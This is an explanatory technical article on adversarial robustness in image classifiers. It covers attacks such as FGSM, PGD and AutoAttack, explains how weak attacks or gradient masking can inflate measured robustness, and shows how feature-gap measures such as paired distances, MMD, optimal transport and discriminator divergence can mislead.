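# Feature gaps and gradient masking as explanations of apparent adversarial robustness

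## Adversarial examples, features and measured robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is a photograph of a panda with each pixel value changed by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. The altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person, but GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled it a gibbon.

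Researchers have since built hundreds of networks meant to resist such inputs. They explain many of these defences in terms of the network's features, the numbers it computes in a hidden layer. An attack shifts those features away from their values for the unaltered image (the natural example), and according to this explanation, the defence reduces the shift. The *feature gap* is the difference between the features of adversarial and natural examples, which researchers measure either pair by pair or between the two sets as a whole.

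However, a small gap and a good test score can also occur because the attack used in the test failed. One common reason is *gradient masking*, where the model's gradients are misleading, so the attack misses harmful inputs that exist. Telling the two cases apart requires some definitions.

### A classifier in two parts

An image classifier turns a grid of pixel values into one score per class. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, follow the usual convention and cut it just before its last layer. Everything up to the cut is a feature extractor F, which maps an input x to a list of numbers F(x), the features. The last layer is linear:

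z = W F(x) + b

The entries of z are the *logits*, one raw score per class, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. This preserves their order, so it does not affect the prediction. Training and many attacks do depend on the softmax, because the usual loss L(x, y), cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y.

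W and b stay fixed once training is over. An attacker who can alter only the input must therefore work through F: if F(x) does not move, neither do the logits. In an ordinary network it moves very easily. Engstrom and colleagues took two unrelated images and adjusted the pixels of the first, step by step, to bring its features as close as possible to those of the second. The adjusted image still looked like the first one, while its features nearly coincided with the second's. On networks trained to resist attack, they could not get near the target features without changing the image far more than the training had allowed for. (That second finding rests on a search that came back empty, which is weaker evidence than a search that succeeds.)

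### The attacker's problem

The limit on the alteration is the *perturbation budget*, ε. In most image work it caps the change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel at once but none by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the customary budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and the brightest value. Within that box around x the attacker looks for the most damaging point:

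maximise L(x′, y) over all x′ that differ from x by at most ε in every pixel value

The *true robust accuracy* of a model is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly at x and at every other point of the box. For a CIFAR-10 image the box has 3,072 dimensions, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that computing the worst case exactly is usually intractable. Random sampling is no substitute, since they calculate that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in a billion. They also concede that pixel budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails under this narrow rule will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

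Goodfellow and colleagues explained why so small a budget goes so far. Take a single linear score, a weighted sum of the pixel values. Add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative. Every pixel then pushes the score the same way, and the total change is ε times the number of pixel values times the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 that comes to about 96 times the average weight, though no pixel value has moved by more than about 3% of its range. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out. Neural networks, they argued, are close enough to linear for the same trick to work on them, with the gradient of the loss (the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises) in place of the weights. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

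x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

FGSM spends the whole budget in one step, on the strength of the slope at the starting point. If the slope changes along the way, the step can miss. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps of size α instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)) )

Here Π moves any pixel value that has left the box back to its edge. The search usually starts at a random point in the box, and careful evaluators repeat it from several. The method is called descent because it minimizes the negative of the loss, which is the same as maximizing the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is about as strong as an attack can be if it uses only gradients, and PGD became the standard test.

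Both methods are *white-box* attacks, in which the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and tries them on the target, which often works because different networks tend to misclassify the same altered inputs. *Gradient-free* attacks query the target but use only its outputs. Some estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and comparing scores, while others search at random. Any of these attacks can be *adaptive*, meaning that it was designed around how a particular defence works.

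The main defence, *adversarial training*, also involves the attacker's problem. The trainer attacks the network as it learns and trains it on the resulting inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues formulated this as a nested problem in which the trainer chooses the weights that minimise the maximum loss within the box, averaged over the data. On CIFAR-10, they approximated the inner maximum with seven PGD steps.

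### Why a test score is an upper limit

Suppose PGD breaks 40 of 100 test inputs, so the *measured robust accuracy* is 60%. If another attack then breaks 15 of the surviving 60, the score drops to 45%, although the model hasn't changed. A broken input stays broken, since anyone can check the altered image, but a later attack may still break an input that has survived. Measured robust accuracy can therefore fall as evaluators add attacks but cannot rise, and true robust accuracy lies at or below it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues that a defender therefore has to show that no attack can work, because a single working attack refutes the defence.

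Evaluators have to count successful attacks input by input, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. If the other attack broke 50 of the 100 inputs when run alone, the model would score 50% against it, and an evaluator who reported only the stronger attack's figure would overstate the model's robustness by five percentage points.

Mądry and colleagues' results for one CIFAR-10 network, all at a budget of 8/255, show how much the number depends on the attack:

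| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on natural examples | 86.0% |

On the last row alone, the network would look almost immune.

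For years evaluators chose and tuned their own attacks, and many chose weak ones. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that halves when progress stalls. Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search towards each of nine wrong classes, using a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which does not change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

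On the released version of the Mądry network, the three gradient-based attacks reduced accuracy to 44.75%, 44.28% and 44.75%, and the fourth attack reduced it to 53.10%. The four combined reduced it to 44.04%, lower than with any single attack, because they succeed on partly different inputs. The gradient-based attacks differed far more on one defence by Pang and colleagues, where APGD-CE left accuracy at 89.48% and targeted APGD-DLR reduced it to 0%. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower score than the original paper for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13.

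AutoAttack is still the standard test of adversarial robustness, and the public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy against it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard at a perturbation limit of 8/255. Their average accuracy under attack is 53.44%. The best network reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on natural images.

These figures are also upper limits. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, showed how much it can overestimate robustness. They placed a small network in front of a finished classifier and trained only the added part, at a tiny learning rate, for at most one pass through the data. They then combined three such models and picked one at random for each query. When the original classifiers had been adversarially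 trained, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.8% under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. RobustBench does not accept randomised models, so this construction could not have topped the leaderboard, but anyone who ran AutoAttack on it independently could have overestimated its robustness.

A formal guarantee proves that no allowed perturbation causes a given input to be misclassified. The share of test inputs with such a guarantee is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. The two limits are occasionally close. For a network by Zhang and colleagues on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the proved lower limit is 93.32% and accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.96%. Such cases are rare because guarantees are hard to obtain for larger networks or larger perturbation budgets, as Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) observe in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free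 adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. Most defences therefore have only the upper limit from attacks.

### Adversarial examples are not a second dataset

Adversarial examples are the inputs that a particular attack found on a particular model, so changing the attack or the model changes the examples. "The adversarial distribution" is therefore not a fixed dataset, such as a collection of night-time photographs, which stays the same whichever model one tests on it.

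Goodfellow and colleagues' early results on MNIST already show this. FGSM examples made on an ordinary network fooled that network 89.4% of the time, but fooled an adversarially trained one only 19.6% of the time. Examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled it 17.9% of the time and the ordinary one 40.9%. Oddly, the adversarially trained network made more errors on examples made on the ordinary network than on those made against itself. If both sets kept to the same perturbation budget, FGSM must have missed some inputs that fool the adversarially trained network, because some examples from the ordinary network succeeded where FGSM's direct attack had failed.

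Because of this dependence, Goodfellow and colleagues had to keep generating new adversarial examples during training to match the current state of the network. A network can also learn to handle the examples from one attack and little else. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with a large perturbation budget, the networks overfitted to those examples and showed no robustness against PGD.

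The same attack on the same model and image can return different adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around one image and found that the end points had very similar losses but were about as far apart as random points in the box of allowed perturbations. An average over "adversarial features" therefore uses only one sample of what the attack could have returned.

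The feature gap depends on the attack, because experimenters compute it on the inputs the attack returns. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's *obscurity* to an attack as its true worst-case loss minus the loss the attack achieves. Counted in errors, obscurity is the share of test inputs for which a harmful perturbation exists but the attack missed it. For each of those inputs, the attack returns an image that the network still classifies correctly, and whose features may still be close to those of the natural image. These misses raise the robustness score and can also shrink the feature gap, so a small gap does not independently confirm a high score.

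A defence with a high score and a small feature gap has only *apparent robustness* so far. Either perturbations within the budget no longer change its features harmfully, or the attack did not find the ones that do.

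## Why matching features should give robustness, and when it does not

Defences reduce how far features move under attack but do not stop the movement completely, and reducing it brings robustness only under certain conditions. Two arguments link smaller movement to robustness. The first compares the features of a single image with those of its perturbed versions, and gives a guarantee of robustness. The second compares the whole set of natural features with the whole set of adversarial ones. It also proves a bound, but the bound allows accuracy under attack to be zero even when the two sets match exactly.

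### The margin condition

Write w_k for the row of W that produces the logit of class k. The correct class y then leads a rival class j by

z_y − z_j = (w_y − w_j) · F(x) + b_y − b_j

When an attacker replaces x with x′, the biases stay put and the lead changes by (w_y − w_j) · (F(x′) − F(x)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of such a product is at most the length of one vector times the length of the other. Suppose every allowed perturbation moves the features by a distance of at most τ. The lead can then shrink by at most τ times the length, or norm, of w_y − w_j. No attack on this image can succeed if, for every rival j,

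z_y − z_j > τ · ‖w_y − w_j‖

If the lead is 3 and the norm is 2, the guarantee holds only when τ is below 1.5, the distance in feature space from F(x) to the boundary between the two classes. When τ is 1, the lead can fall by at most 2, so the correct class stays ahead by at least 1. When τ is 2, the lead could fall by 4, to −1, so the correct class is no longer guaranteed to stay ahead. The image may still be safe, because the attacker needs a perturbation that moves the features almost straight towards the rival class, and the budget may not allow one.

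A feature distance therefore means little without the weights applied to the features. Dividing every feature by ten and multiplying W by ten shrinks the paired gap tenfold but leaves all the logits the same. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) use a ratio that this rescaling does not change. They divide the farthest that a small perturbation can move a layer's output, averaged over images, by the average distance between the outputs for two different images.

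The condition covers every allowed perturbation, but a defence trains on the perturbed images that its attack returns. The feature movement on those images gives only a lower bound on τ, whereas the guarantee needs an upper bound. In the example above, PGD might return an image whose features have moved by 1 while some other point in the box moves them by 2. An evaluator who took τ to be 1 would then declare the original image safe when it might not be. PGD also searches for a high loss, and the features need not move most where the loss is highest.

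Averages hide the same problem because training usually reduces the mean gap over many images, while the condition has to hold for each image. The mean movement can be 0.5 even if nine images in ten don't move at all and the tenth moves by 5.

### A bound for whole distributions

The other argument comes from domain adaptation, the study of classifiers that learn from one kind of data (the source) and then have to work on another (the target). A typical case is a spam filter that learns from the mail of existing users and then has to serve a new one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on the target error. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, applied it with natural features as the source and adversarial features as the target, and built the training method called feature desensitization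 on the result:

adversarial error ≤ natural error + ½ d + c

(The original theorem has a further term for finite samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

The divergence d measures how far apart the natural and adversarial features are, relative to a chosen family of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the family disagree with each other at some rate on natural features and at some rate on adversarial ones, and d is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs. Researchers can estimate d without class labels by training a discriminator to tell the two sets of features apart. If the two sets have the same distribution, every pair disagrees equally often on both, so d is 0.

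The last term, c, is the lowest sum of natural and adversarial error that any single classifier in the family can achieve. Ben-David and colleagues call it λ.

To prove the bound, let h be the trained classifier and h* the one that achieves c. On adversarial features, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. This disagreement rate differs by at most ½ d between adversarial and natural features. On natural features, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their natural errors. The adversarial error of h is therefore at most its natural error plus ½ d plus c, where c is the sum of the natural and adversarial errors of h*.

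This is attractive as a training recipe because a trainer can reduce the natural error and the divergence at the same time, which leaves only c. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small c as the relevant case for domain adaptation, and note that when c is large, no classifier does well on both domains.

### Two classes that trade places

Suppose the network computes a single feature, which is +1 for every natural image of class A and −1 for every natural image of class B, and the classes are equally common. The classifier predicts A for positive values and B for negative ones, so it makes no errors on natural images. Now suppose the attack moves every A to −1 and every B to +1.

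Half of the natural features are at +1 and half at −1, and the same is true of the adversarial features. The distributions are identical, so d is 0, and no discriminator could do better than guess. Accuracy under attack is also 0. The bound still holds, because c has absorbed the whole failure. With only two feature values there are four possible classifiers:

| Prediction | Natural error | Adversarial error | Total |
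| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A at +1, B at −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B at +1, A at −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A everywhere | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| B everywhere | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Every total is 1, so c is 1 and the bound only guarantees that the adversarial error is at most 100%. The paired gap would have revealed the problem, because every image has moved by 2, the full distance between the classes.

Bashivan and colleagues describe c as constant with respect to the classifier h. That is correct while the features are fixed, but this kind of training changes the features and therefore c. A person would label both the natural and the perturbed images correctly, so some function of the pixels has almost no error on either set. In the example, c is 1 only because this particular feature extractor puts perturbed As where natural Bs belong. Training that lowers d can therefore raise c, and the sum may not improve.

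*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) had already given an example of this kind for ordinary domain adaptation. In it, the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ have label 1. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 3/2 have label 1. A classifier that predicts 1 between −½ and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, makes no errors in either domain. Shifting the source up by one and the target down by one makes the two distributions identical, since both now cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, but label 1 is in the upper half for the source and in the lower half for the target. Whatever a classifier predicts at a given point, it is wrong in exactly one of the two domains, so the two error rates always add up to 1. Matching has raised c from 0 to 1, and any reduction in source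 error now increases target error by the same amount.

They also proved an upper bound that replaces c with the average disagreement between the two domains' correct labels. For matched features, this term measures how much the correct labels for the same feature value differ between the domains. In the swap, the labels always differ, so the term is 1.

Another of their theorems gives a lower limit on the combined error, but it is easy to misapply here. With perfectly matched features, the limit depends entirely on how much the class proportions differ between source and target. An adversarial example keeps the label of the image it came from, so the proportions are normally equal and the limit is zero. The limit is also zero in Zhao and colleagues' own example, as they point out, although the combined error there is 1. The limit can be above zero if a trainer matches natural features only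 against successful adversarial examples, since some classes are easier to attack than others. Even then it is low. If two equally common classes became an 80/20 mixture, the limit would be about 3.7%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes learning invariant features as "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ. For adversarial examples, the swap is a more serious flaw, and it can happen even when the proportions are equal.

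### Matching class by class

The swap disappears if the trainer compares natural As with adversarial As, and natural Bs with adversarial Bs. In the swap, natural As are all at +1 and adversarial As are all at −1, so the divergence within class A is as large as it can be, and training can reduce it. Once natural and adversarial features match within each class, any classifier on top of them errs equally often on natural and adversarial examples of that class. The adversarial error then equals the natural error, and c is twice the lowest natural error that the family can reach.

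Domain adaptation usually cannot match features class by class, because the target data has no labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) concludes that success in domain adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about things nobody can observe. Adversarial examples made from labelled images do have labels, and Bashivan and colleagues use these labels to give each class its own discriminator.

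Matching features class by class still allows the features of individual images to change. For example, two cat images may exchange features, which usually does no harm. A more serious limit is that the equality holds only for the adversarial examples used in the comparison and may not hold for those a stronger attack would find.

### Real attacks do imitate other classes

On undefended networks, small perturbations can bring an image's features close to those of an unrelated image. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered source images to imitate the features of unrelated "guide" images, changing no pixel value by more than 10/255. The search did not use class labels, yet Caffenet, an ImageNet classifier of that period, assigned 95 of 100 altered images to the guide's class and none to the source's. Five other networks assigned the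 guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

The altered images' features moved far from those of their sources. Over more than 20,000 pairs, only 8% of the altered images stayed closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other. Their new features also resembled those of natural images. On Caffenet, 71% of the altered images had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as their guide, and in two further tests their features fitted in with those of nearby natural images. This is the worst case for a comparison of overall distributions, because each altered image has natural-looking features that belong to a different image. However, a network trained to match features may be harder to manipulate in this way, as adversarially trained networks appear to be.

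Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that an adversarial perturbation often adds real evidence for the wrong class. They define a "feature" as any function that turns an input into a number, not just a hidden-layer value. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is *useful* if y · f(x) is positive on average, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays positive after an attacker has made y · f(x) as small as the budget allows. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful.

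In its main experiment, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a target class, then relabelled the image as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. When the targets were chosen at random, a new network trained on this set classified 63.3% of unmodified test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing.

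In a harder version, every class had a fixed target, so every picture labelled "deer", for example, showed a cat. A network that learned the visible shapes would call real cats deer and score close to zero, but the trained network scored 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns, invisible to people, that help to recognise deer in natural photographs. This version is better evidence than the one with random targets, where a perturbation can also leak a little of the robust features, as Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge.

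The replies have narrowed this conclusion but not overturned it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed the attack so that it fooled one network while ten others still favoured the right class. These images fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, while ordinary PGD images fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. A network trained on the images from the changed attack scored 2.5% on real test images, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD images. So some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network and carry no general information. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never denied this, and that fixing such bugs would leave the non-robust features in place.

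Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful non-robust features are. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using supervised learning and three methods that learn without labels. For each method, they divided the resulting accuracy by the method's accuracy with unmodified images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones, which suggests that non-robust features work more like shortcuts for supervised learning.

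In the most recent reply, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) find both kinds of perturbation in ordinary PGD attacks. They checked whether each successful perturbation also changed the output of four separately trained copies of the network. With small budgets, many perturbations affected only the attacked network, but with larger ones, most affected the copies too. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the budget had to reach about 32/255 before most perturbations affected the copies.

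Which kind an attack uses hardly matters for the swap, since either can push an image into another class's region of feature space. It matters more for testing, because an evaluator who relies on transfer attacks will miss most perturbations that work on only one network.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered unrelated images until their features in an adversarially trained network matched those of real training images, then gave each altered image the label of the image it matched. A network trained in the ordinary way on this set was somewhat robust, which they took as evidence that the set contained mainly robust features. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, the network kept only 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Li and colleagues also found little robustness once they used AutoAttack. Training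 on images that match a robust network's features is therefore not enough to make another network robust.

### Harmless large gaps and harmful small ones

A network can also be robust while its features move a lot. The prediction depends on differences between logits, and with ten classes only nine of those differences are independent. ResNet-18, a common network for CIFAR-10, has 512 features in its last hidden layer, so the features can move any distance in at least 503 independent directions without changing the prediction. An attack that moved them by 100 in those directions would produce a large paired gap but no errors. The margin condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for robustness, and a method that penalises all movement equally also penalises harmless movement.

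A feature gap of zero is easy to get. Zhao and colleagues mention a feature extractor that returns the same value for every input, which matches any two sets perfectly but is useless for classification. Measuring natural accuracy would reveal this case, but not a subtler version of it.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that they could run backwards. Its final layer produced the logits and a much larger set of "nuisance" values that played no role in classification. They combined the logits of one image with the nuisance values of another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the same 1,000 logits as the first. A gradient search on an ordinary ResNet-152 gave similar results, with approximately equal logits. The classifiers performed normally on natural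 images, yet the subject of an image could change completely with little or no change in the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues use the term *invariance-based adversarial examples* for inputs whose true class changes while the prediction stays the same.

Those images could differ from the original by any amount. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the same failure within the perturbation budget on MNIST, where a few changed strokes can turn a 3 into a 5. Their automated attack took the closest training image of another class, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. They also made some examples by hand. An example succeeded only if more than 70% of the people who labelled it agreed on a new digit. At a budget of 0.4 (40% of the pixel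 range), 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the manual ones succeeded.

They then tested a network that had a formal guarantee at this budget for 87% of the test images. On the new examples, it agreed with the human labels in 60% of automated cases and 12% of manual ones. The guarantee held, since the prediction stayed the same, but the correct label had changed. The problem can also appear in networks without a guarantee. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that networks trained for this kind of robustness are more vulnerable to such examples than undefended ones.

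A budget of 0.4 is about 13 times the 8/255 customary for CIFAR-10, so these figures do not apply directly to that dataset. But Tramèr and colleagues also found increased vulnerability on MNIST in networks trained for budgets below 0.1, and they expect the same trade-off on harder image tasks once networks for those tasks become robust to large enough perturbations. A smaller budget avoids some label changes but excludes larger perturbations that people would consider irrelevant. A distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

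## How the feature gap is measured

To measure a feature gap, researchers attack a set of natural images, pass the original and attacked versions through the network, and record the features at a chosen layer. They then compare the features pair by pair or as two whole sets.

### Distances within a pair

Suppose a network computes two features, which are (10, 2) for a natural image and (7, 6) for its adversarial version. The features have changed by −3 and +4. The most common paired gap is the L2 distance, the length of a straight line between the two points:

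‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ = √(3² + 4²) = 5

The L∞ distance is the largest change in any single feature, which is 4 here. The L∞ and L2 distances can differ much more in a real network. If each of ResNet-18's 512 features changes by 1, the L∞ distance is 1 but the L2 distance is about 22.6. The L∞ distance therefore stays small when many features each change slightly, even though these changes can add up in the logits as small pixel changes do.

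Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two feature vectors:

1 − F(x) · F(x′) / ( ‖F(x)‖₂ ‖F(x′)‖₂ )

The feature gap is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. In the example it is 0.13. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, train a network with a variant that takes the absolute value of the product in the numerator. This variant is also 0 for opposite vectors, so it is reliable only if the features cannot be negative.

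All of these distances require each natural image to be matched with its own adversarial version. They also count harmless movement in full.

### The problem of scale

In the same example, let the logit of class A be the first feature and the logit of class B the second. Now divide every feature by 10 and multiply the final weights by 10:

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
| --- | --- | --- |
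| Natural features | (10, 2) | (1, 0.2) |
| Adversarial features | (7, 6) | (0.7, 0.6) |
| Natural logits | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 |
| Adversarial logits | 7 and 6 | 7 and 6 |
| L2 gap | 5 | 0.5 |
| Cosine distance | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Training that penalises the L2 gap can lower the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging the classifier's weights to match. This adds no robustness, because every attack on the pixels works as well as before. Bashivan and colleagues make this shortcut harder by normalising the features before passing them to the classifier and the discriminator.

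The rescaling does not change cosine distance, but cosine distance ignores the length of the feature vector, which can affect the prediction when the last layer has biases. Suppose the features are (1, 2), the logit of class A is the first feature plus 2, and the logit of class B is the second feature. The logits are 3 and 2, so the network predicts A. An attack that triples both features raises the logits to 5 and 6, which changes the prediction to B even though the cosine distance between the original and attacked features is 0.

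A network can also shrink its cosine distances without becoming more robust. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine distance of 1. Adding 10 to every feature turns them into (11, 10) and (10, 11), and the distance drops below 0.005. Changing the biases to compensate can keep the logits the same.

### The distance between classes as a yardstick

Comparing the L2 gap with the distances between natural images, much as Engstrom and colleagues do, removes the effect of both tricks, since a constant shift cancels out too. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training*, made this kind of comparison for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with three variants of adversarial training. Most of their values fell within these ranges:

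| Natural image compared with | L2 distance | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own adversarial version | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Images of other classes | 2.0 to 18.0 | 0.1 to 0.5 |

Cosine similarity is 1 minus cosine distance. An L2 gap of 2.5 is hard to interpret without other distances for comparison. Here it is small compared with the distance to most images of other classes, but larger than the distance to the nearest ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leaves some natural images poorly aligned with their adversarial versions.

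This is still a rough measure, because the decision boundary lies somewhere between the classes and an attack can succeed without covering the whole distance to another class. The ratio also includes features that the classifier ignores. If those features vary a lot between natural images, they increase the distance between classes, which makes the gap look smaller.

### Distances between two sets

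A distribution gap ignores which adversarial image came from which natural one. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k(a, b) that scores how similar two feature vectors are. The usual Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2s²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width s determines how quickly it falls. Then

MMD² = (average k within the natural set) + (average k within the adversarial set) − 2 × (average k between the sets)

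For example, two natural images might each be described by a single feature, with values 0 and 2, which an attack changes to 1 and 3. With a width of 1, the kernel is 1 at distance 0, 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3. Within each set, two comparisons are of a point with itself and two are at distance 2, so the average is (1 + 1 + 0.135 + 0.135) / 4 = 0.568. Between the sets, three comparisons are at distance 1 and one is at distance 3, so the average is (3 × 0.607 + 0.011) / 4 = 0.458. MMD² is therefore 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.458, or about 0.22.

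The result depends heavily on the kernel. Earlier researchers compared natural and adversarial images using a Gaussian kernel and found no difference. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) reproduced that failure on CIFAR-10 in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. They then built a kernel from a classifier's last hidden layer, tuned its widths to separate the two sets, and detected the difference reliably. An MMD near zero may therefore only mean that the kernel was unsuitable. Gao and colleagues also warn against drawing several adversarial images from one natural image, because standard significance tests assume independent samples and would produce too many false positives.

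*Optimal-transport distance*, also called Wasserstein distance, is the least average distance that the points of one set must travel to coincide with the other set. For two sets of n points, it is

W = the minimum, over all one-to-one matchings, of (1/n) Σ ‖a_i − b_match(i)‖₂

In the example, matching 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 gives an average distance of 1, while the other matching gives 2, so W is 1. Pairing each image with its own adversarial version is one of the permitted matchings, so W cannot exceed the average paired gap. Estimating W takes many images when there are hundreds of features. Even two samples of natural images will then be some distance apart, so an evaluator needs that distance as a baseline.

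The third measure is the divergence d, which researchers estimate with a discriminator. Bashivan and colleagues add the share of natural features that it identifies correctly to the share of adversarial features that it identifies correctly, and call the sum α. The estimated divergence is

d = 2 × |α − 1|

If the discriminator correctly classifies 80% of natural features and 70% of adversarial ones, α is 1.5 and d is 1. The domain-adaptation bound adds half of d to the permitted adversarial error, which is 50 percentage points in this case. At 95% accuracy on both sets, d is 1.8 and the bound adds 90 points, so it is almost useless.

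The bound requires the best discriminator from a family that can express every disagreement between two classifiers. Training may not find that discriminator, and a weak one makes the gap look small, just as a weak attack does. In the example, a discriminator limited to a single threshold is right 75% of the time, so d is 1, while one that can learn any rule is always right, so d is 2.

Bashivan and colleagues plotted the estimated divergence against the difference between adversarial and natural error for several attacks and budgets on CIFAR-10, and the two rose and fell together. This supports the link between feature gaps and errors under a given attack, although a failed attack can lower both. They estimated the divergence with the discriminator from training, which the feature extractor had learned to fool, so a new discriminator trained on the finished network would be a stricter test.

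The following table applies the measures to the example, to a rescaled version of it, and to an attack that makes the two images trade places:

| Change in the two features | Mean paired gap | Optimal transport | MMD², width 1 | d, best discriminator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 → 1 and 2 → 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 2 |
| The same, with all features divided by 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 0 → 2 and 2 → 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

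Scaling affects MMD because the kernel width stayed at 1. Had the width also been divided by 10, MMD² would still be 0.22.

### Comparing class by class

Measuring each class separately reveals the swap if the two images belong to different classes. Within each class, the optimal-transport distance is then 2, MMD² is 1.73 and d is 2.

A class-conditional measure needs labels and enough images in every class. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, but CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, has 100 per class. Bashivan and colleagues give one discriminator the label as an extra input, so they don't have to train a separate network for each class.

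An evaluator has to group the images by their true class. Grouping them by predicted class would put each successful adversarial example among natural images of the class the network mistakes it for, and the gap could disappear again.

### Similarity of whole representations

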